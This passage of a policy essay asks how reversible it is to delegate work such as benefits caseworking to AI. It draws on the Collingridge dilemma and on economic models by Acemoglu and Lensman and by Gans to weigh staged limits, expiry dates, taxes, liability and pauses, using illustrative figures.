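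The Navy's rule for ocean crossings is stricter in one respect, because it requires crews to practice the skill at sea. A similar rule for AI could require an organization to do a set share of its real work without AI. Someone would also have to check that the organization complied. No authority supervises the Swedish shops' duty to accept cash, and the law gives individual customers no right to pay in cash. At a benefits office, an inspector could have the AI system switched off on a day chosen without warning and count how many claims the caseworkers decided correctly.

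## When to intervene: the Collingridge dilemma

An inspector can test whether a benefits office could manage without AI only while the office still has caseworkers. A legislature that wants such tests should therefore require them early, when it may have little evidence that anyone will ever need to take the work back. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

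### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Later generations could see the pollution but found it very hard to change anything, because so many other technologies had come to depend on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Lost skills and specialized equipment can similarly make delegation to AI hard to reverse.

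Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, because he thought better forecasting wouldn't solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake would do little damage before they fixed it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list some warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle. By this standard, an office that rents an AI system for a year and keeps some caseworkers deciding real claims has made a correctable decision, unlike a retailer that builds a warehouse only robots can use.

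Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast. The employers Kulveit and colleagues describe, who stop investing in skills, follow the same pattern.

### What the critics dispute

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution or the damage the pollution would do. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Croy therefore recommends that developers pursue some correctable options without requiring every option to be correctable. His objection is only partly convincing for delegation, because an office already knows what it costs to train a caseworker, though it knows much less about how often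 it will need one.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) question three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. Much modern research aims at practical uses from the start, so people can judge its purposes before they know its consequences. Researchers and many others can also influence a technology from within, whereas Collingridge mostly imagined a government controlling it from outside. They add that he was vague about what counts as "early" or "late".

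Their point about purposes applies quite well to AI. If a vendor advertises a system as a replacement for junior staff, a regulator can foresee a shortage of experienced staff. But the regulator can't tell from that purpose how many valid claims the system will refuse.

Genus and Stirling think Collingridge's ideas deserve more attention, but they find his treatment of power weak. He doesn't explain how to identify the people a technology will affect or how to give them a say. They also see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change that call for rapid, large-scale action. In a later book, Collingridge wanted interested groups to share power, each with a veto. A veto could protect claimants before an office delegates its decisions to AI, but afterward the vendor could use its veto to block a return to caseworkers.

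### How long can a society afford to watch?

Suppose a society can rule out a delegation today and lose benefits worth 10. Alternatively, it can delegate and watch for a harm that has a 30% chance of being real. The harm would do damage of 2 a year, and the society would find out after T years whether it was real. It would then reverse the delegation, at a cost that starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year. (The numbers are invented, and there is no discounting.) The expected cost of delegating and watching is

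0.3 × (2T + 10 × 1.2^T).

This is below 10 only if the answer arrives within about 4.8 years. If the reversal cost grows by 5% a year, the society can wait about 8.9 years.

| Years until the answer | Expected cost, 20% growth | Expected cost, 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 17.7 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 10.9 |

When the reversal cost grows at 20%, the society should delegate if it expects an answer in four years and refuse if it expects one in six. Few regulators could forecast the date that precisely, so they might do better to change the model's other parameters. If the answer will take six years, slowing the growth of the reversal cost to 5%, perhaps by having some people keep practicing the work, makes delegation worthwhile as long as the slowdown costs less than about 2.4.

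Discounting allows a longer wait, because the cost of reversal lies in the future. At a discount rate of 5%, the two limits rise to about 6 and 17 years. A society that cares less about the future will therefore wait longer, which raises the cost for whoever has to reverse the delegation.

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, makes a general case for acting early. In Kim's Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model, AI and regulation both spread along S-shaped curves, and the burden on society is the gap between them. Starting regulation a year earlier reduces the burden by 64%, while halving the two-year rollout reduces it by only 30%. But the earlier start moves the midpoint of the regulation curve by a year and the faster rollout by only six months, so much of the difference comes from the choice of comparison. Kim acknowledges that the model rests on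 theoretical assumptions and lacks extensive historical data. The model also leaves out uncertainty about whether regulation is needed, so acting early can never be a mistake in the model.

### The case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. The economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology's productivity grows at rate g_N, which is faster than the old one's rate, g_O. But with probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster that damages every sector using it. Those sectors then try to switch back, but each has a probability η of being unable to.

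Society learns simply by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so each quiet year makes people a little more confident that none is coming:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their example, the chance of a disaster, μ, starts at 20%, and λ is 5% a year. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

Let Q_O and Q_N be the productivity of the old and new technologies, and ρ the discount rate. The damage in sector i is δ_i times Q_N, and the sector's output with the new technology is α times Q_N. A planner who wants the best result for society adopts the new technology in sector i when

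αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ_i − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, μλ is the current yearly risk of disaster, and the brackets contain what a sector loses if it gets stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output. The right side shrinks as μ falls, so the planner adopts first in the sectors with the least potential damage and moves on to the others as confidence grows.

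Irreversibility is the only reason for delay in this model. If every sector could switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and the planner would adopt everywhere as soon as the new technology was more productive. With η at 50%, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes about 43 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year. With η at 10%, their formula gives about 22 years. Making delegation easier to reverse could therefore bring its benefits forward by about two decades in this example.

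The table shows the share of sectors that should have adopted the new technology by each date if no disaster has occurred. It uses the paper's formula and settings, with the old technology growing by 2% a year, a discount rate of 4%, and damage ranging from one to five times a sector's output.

| Years | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | under 1% |
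| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | all | 58% |
| 60 | all | all |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. It also takes longer with the faster-growing technology, even though that technology is more useful. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so getting stuck with it becomes much worse. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices little of their total value. In the formula, a permanent loss equals 1/(ρ − g_N) times its first-year value, or about 71 times for the slower technology and 500 times for the faster one.

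The second multiple is so large because 3.8% growth almost cancels the 4% discount rate. At a 6% discount rate, the same formula reverses the ranking, with full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one. Faster progress can therefore be a reason for either slower or faster adoption, depending on the discount rate.

Firms adopt earlier than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm's own loss is the square root of the social damage, so a firm in a sector with damage of 5 bears only about 2.2. All firms would have adopted the slower-growing technology after about 30 years instead of 43. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Filling social media with AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so the most dangerous use might come first.

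### When harms appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that society discovers a harm only by using AI, so society learns nothing by waiting. Wider use makes discovery more likely.

There are two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, also does damage d, which is larger than b. If society adopts AI for a share x of its work in the first period and AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period is x. If adoption is reversible, adopting fully in the first period is worth

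b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is now the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result now, and the last is the benefit of continuing if AI proves safe. Adoption can be worthwhile even if b − μd is negative, because the early loss pays for information.

The next table compares his assumption with Acemoglu and Lensman's, which he calls "lab learning" because society could find the harm without adopting AI. It uses b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 1, with a 50% chance of finding a harm through lab learning. The figures come from his payoff formulas because some solutions printed in the draft don't follow from them.

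| Share adopted in the first period | Chance of harm 20% | Chance of harm 28% |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | none |
| Learning from use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning from use, irreversible | 67% | 43% |
| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | none |
| Lab learning, irreversible | none | none |

At a 28% chance of harm, adopting AI loses money on average, so a society that couldn't learn would avoid it. A society that can learn from using AI and can later stop using it should adopt it for all its work. If it can learn but can't stop, it should still use AI for 43% of its work to find out whether the rest would be safe. At a 20% chance of harm, adoption is profitable on average, but a society that can't reverse it has a reason to keep some work from AI while it learns.

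The two models therefore differ mainly in whether they assume that information arrives without adoption, an assumption Hanemann identified in Arrow and Fisher's work on wilderness. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, though they think people can recognize many misuses before a technology is in full use. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk.

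Each assumption suits some harms of delegation. Gans expects lab learning to work best where real use resembles the test, as with medicines or building materials, and less well where people change their behavior in response to AI. A benefits office can find many errors by running its AI system on old claims, but it can't learn this way whether caseworkers will stop checking the system's decisions or how many trainees it will lack in ten years. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

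A single office can wait and watch other offices that have already adopted the system, but a whole society can do this only if another country adopts it first. Some harms, such as a shortage of experts, also take years to appear anywhere.

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of work given to AI, which probably overstates how much use is needed to discover it. Suppose that adopting AI for a tenth of the work would reveal a real harm 80% of the time. If the chance of harm is 28% and adoption can't be reversed, such a trial is worth 0.47 over the two periods, compared with 0.03 for the 43% adoption in the table. A small trial this informative is better than either rapid adoption or waiting.

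### Limits, expiry dates and reviews

A staged limit allows delegation for part of the work and raises the permitted share as evidence accumulates. It can also keep delegation reversible across a whole industry. In the insurance example, an insurer that regretted using AI would switch back on its own as long as fewer than two thirds of insurers had delegated. Capping the share of insurers that delegate at 60% would therefore keep delegation reversible even if the regulator did not know whether the harm was real. The cap would cost the other 40% of insurers the savings from AI, and the regulator would have to decide which firms could delegate.

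Acemoglu and Lensman study a limit by sector, which they call a regulatory sandbox, that bars the most dangerous uses until a set date. In the EU AI Act, the term means a supervised setting in which developers test a system before selling it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents these supervised sandboxes as part of an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because authorities can suspend a test if serious problems appear. As adopted, the Act gave each member state until August 2026 to set one up. Such a sandbox is good for finding a faulty system but is unlikely to last long enough to show whether an office's staff lose their skills.

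A review clause requires someone to reconsider a delegation on a set date, but the delegation continues if they do nothing. An expiry date ends the delegation unless someone renews it. The difference matters if officials tend to put off unpleasant decisions. Suppose the answer in the earlier timing example arrives after four years and the reversal cost grows by 20% a year. If officials fail to act then, they reverse the delegation only after eight years. With a review clause that leads to action half the time, delegating has an expected cost of 13.2, compared with 10 for refusing. With an expiry date that works 90% of the time, the expected cost is 9.5. Under either rule, delegating is worthwhile only if the rule works at least about 85% of the time.

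Expiry dates can end a useful delegation because a legislature is too busy to renew it. And if the office has no caseworkers left when the permission expires, the legislature will probably renew it whatever the evidence shows. The date should therefore come while people can still take over, ideally when a contract ends or equipment is due for replacement.

A late review can also waste good information. If the answer arrives after four years but the first review comes after six, the expected cost rises from 8.6 to 12.6. Most of the increase comes from growth in the reversal cost, so the faster that cost grows, the more often a regulator should review the delegation.

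### Taxes and liability

A tax can slow adoption without a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal tax on using the new technology in sector i is

μλη_i(δ_i − γ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N),

where γ_i is the part of the damage that firms bear themselves. The tax makes firms count the expected damage to everyone else. In the most dangerous sector of their square-root example, with 2.6% growth, it starts at about 99% of the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster it is 42%, and after 40 years it is 16%.

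The tax is proportional to η_i, the chance of getting stuck. A regulator could therefore charge less to organizations that have shown they can return work to people, giving organizations a reason to maintain a human reserve. An organization that cut its chance of getting stuck from 50% to 10% would pay a fifth as much. The regulator would have to test the reserve, since organizations could otherwise claim the discount without having a working one.

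Setting a separate tax for each sector takes more information than most governments have. A single tax rate is simpler, but it can't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology when those most dangerous to society are the safest for firms. Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining a single tax with a delay for the most dangerous sectors generally works better than either policy alone.

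*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favorable to liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it occurs. The paper models two competing versions of a technology, either of which could prove harmful. Banning one version can be a serious mistake if that version turns out to be safe or the alternative turns out to be worse. Firms that expect to pay for any harm consider that risk when they choose between versions, so the regulator doesn't have to predict which one is harmful.

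Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes imposed after a disaster, partly because governments might not carry out the threat. In their model, firms that can switch back after a disaster do so anyway, and taxing those that can't changes nothing. Liability has the same weakness, since it deters a firm from entering a dangerous arrangement only if the firm believes it will have to pay and will still have the money. In the insurance example, making insurers fully liable after 90% had delegated did not bring any of them back. The same rule in force from the start might have deterred many of them from delegating.

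Gans also challenges paying to keep alternatives available. He finds that if the leading technology might be harmful, society may do better to improve it until its benefits outweigh even the harm than to spread research across several versions. For delegation, this would mean spending money on a better AI system instead of on spare caseworkers. That could make sense for errors a developer can fix, but it does little for an office whose vendor withdraws the system or whose courts require a human decision.

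### Pausing AI and returning work to people

In 2023 an open letter, quoted in Gans's work on learning about harms, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Offices that already use AI could keep using it during such a pause, and their caseworkers would continue to get out of practice, so the pause would not reverse delegation. In the timing example, six months would add almost 1 to a reversal cost that started at 10.

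A pause could still help if researchers used the time to find harms sooner. Learning whether the systems are harmful after four years instead of six reduces the expected cost of delegating from 12.6 to 8.6. If the pause didn't help researchers learn this sooner, the expected cost would stay at 12.6, because the reversal cost grows while people use the existing systems.

Returning to human work may also be easier during a pause. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, better AI raises the level of skill people have to regain. A pause would hold that level steady while they practiced. But they would have no more reason to practice than before unless someone ordered or encouraged them to.

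US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The controls came three days after the model's release, so customers had little to undo. The government could also correct its decision quickly, and the suspension lasted only 19 days. The controls were neither a general pause in development nor a return of work to people.

By Collingridge's standard, the government acted while the model was still easy to control but before much could be known about its effects. Three days of public use could reveal very little about how people would come to depend on it. But the government was concerned about a technique for getting around the model's safeguards, which researchers can study without waiting for widespread use. Acting within days makes sense for harms like that. A government worried about lost skills would have had nothing to measure after three days. By the time it could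 measure a loss, a 19-day suspension would have been far too short for people to relearn the work.
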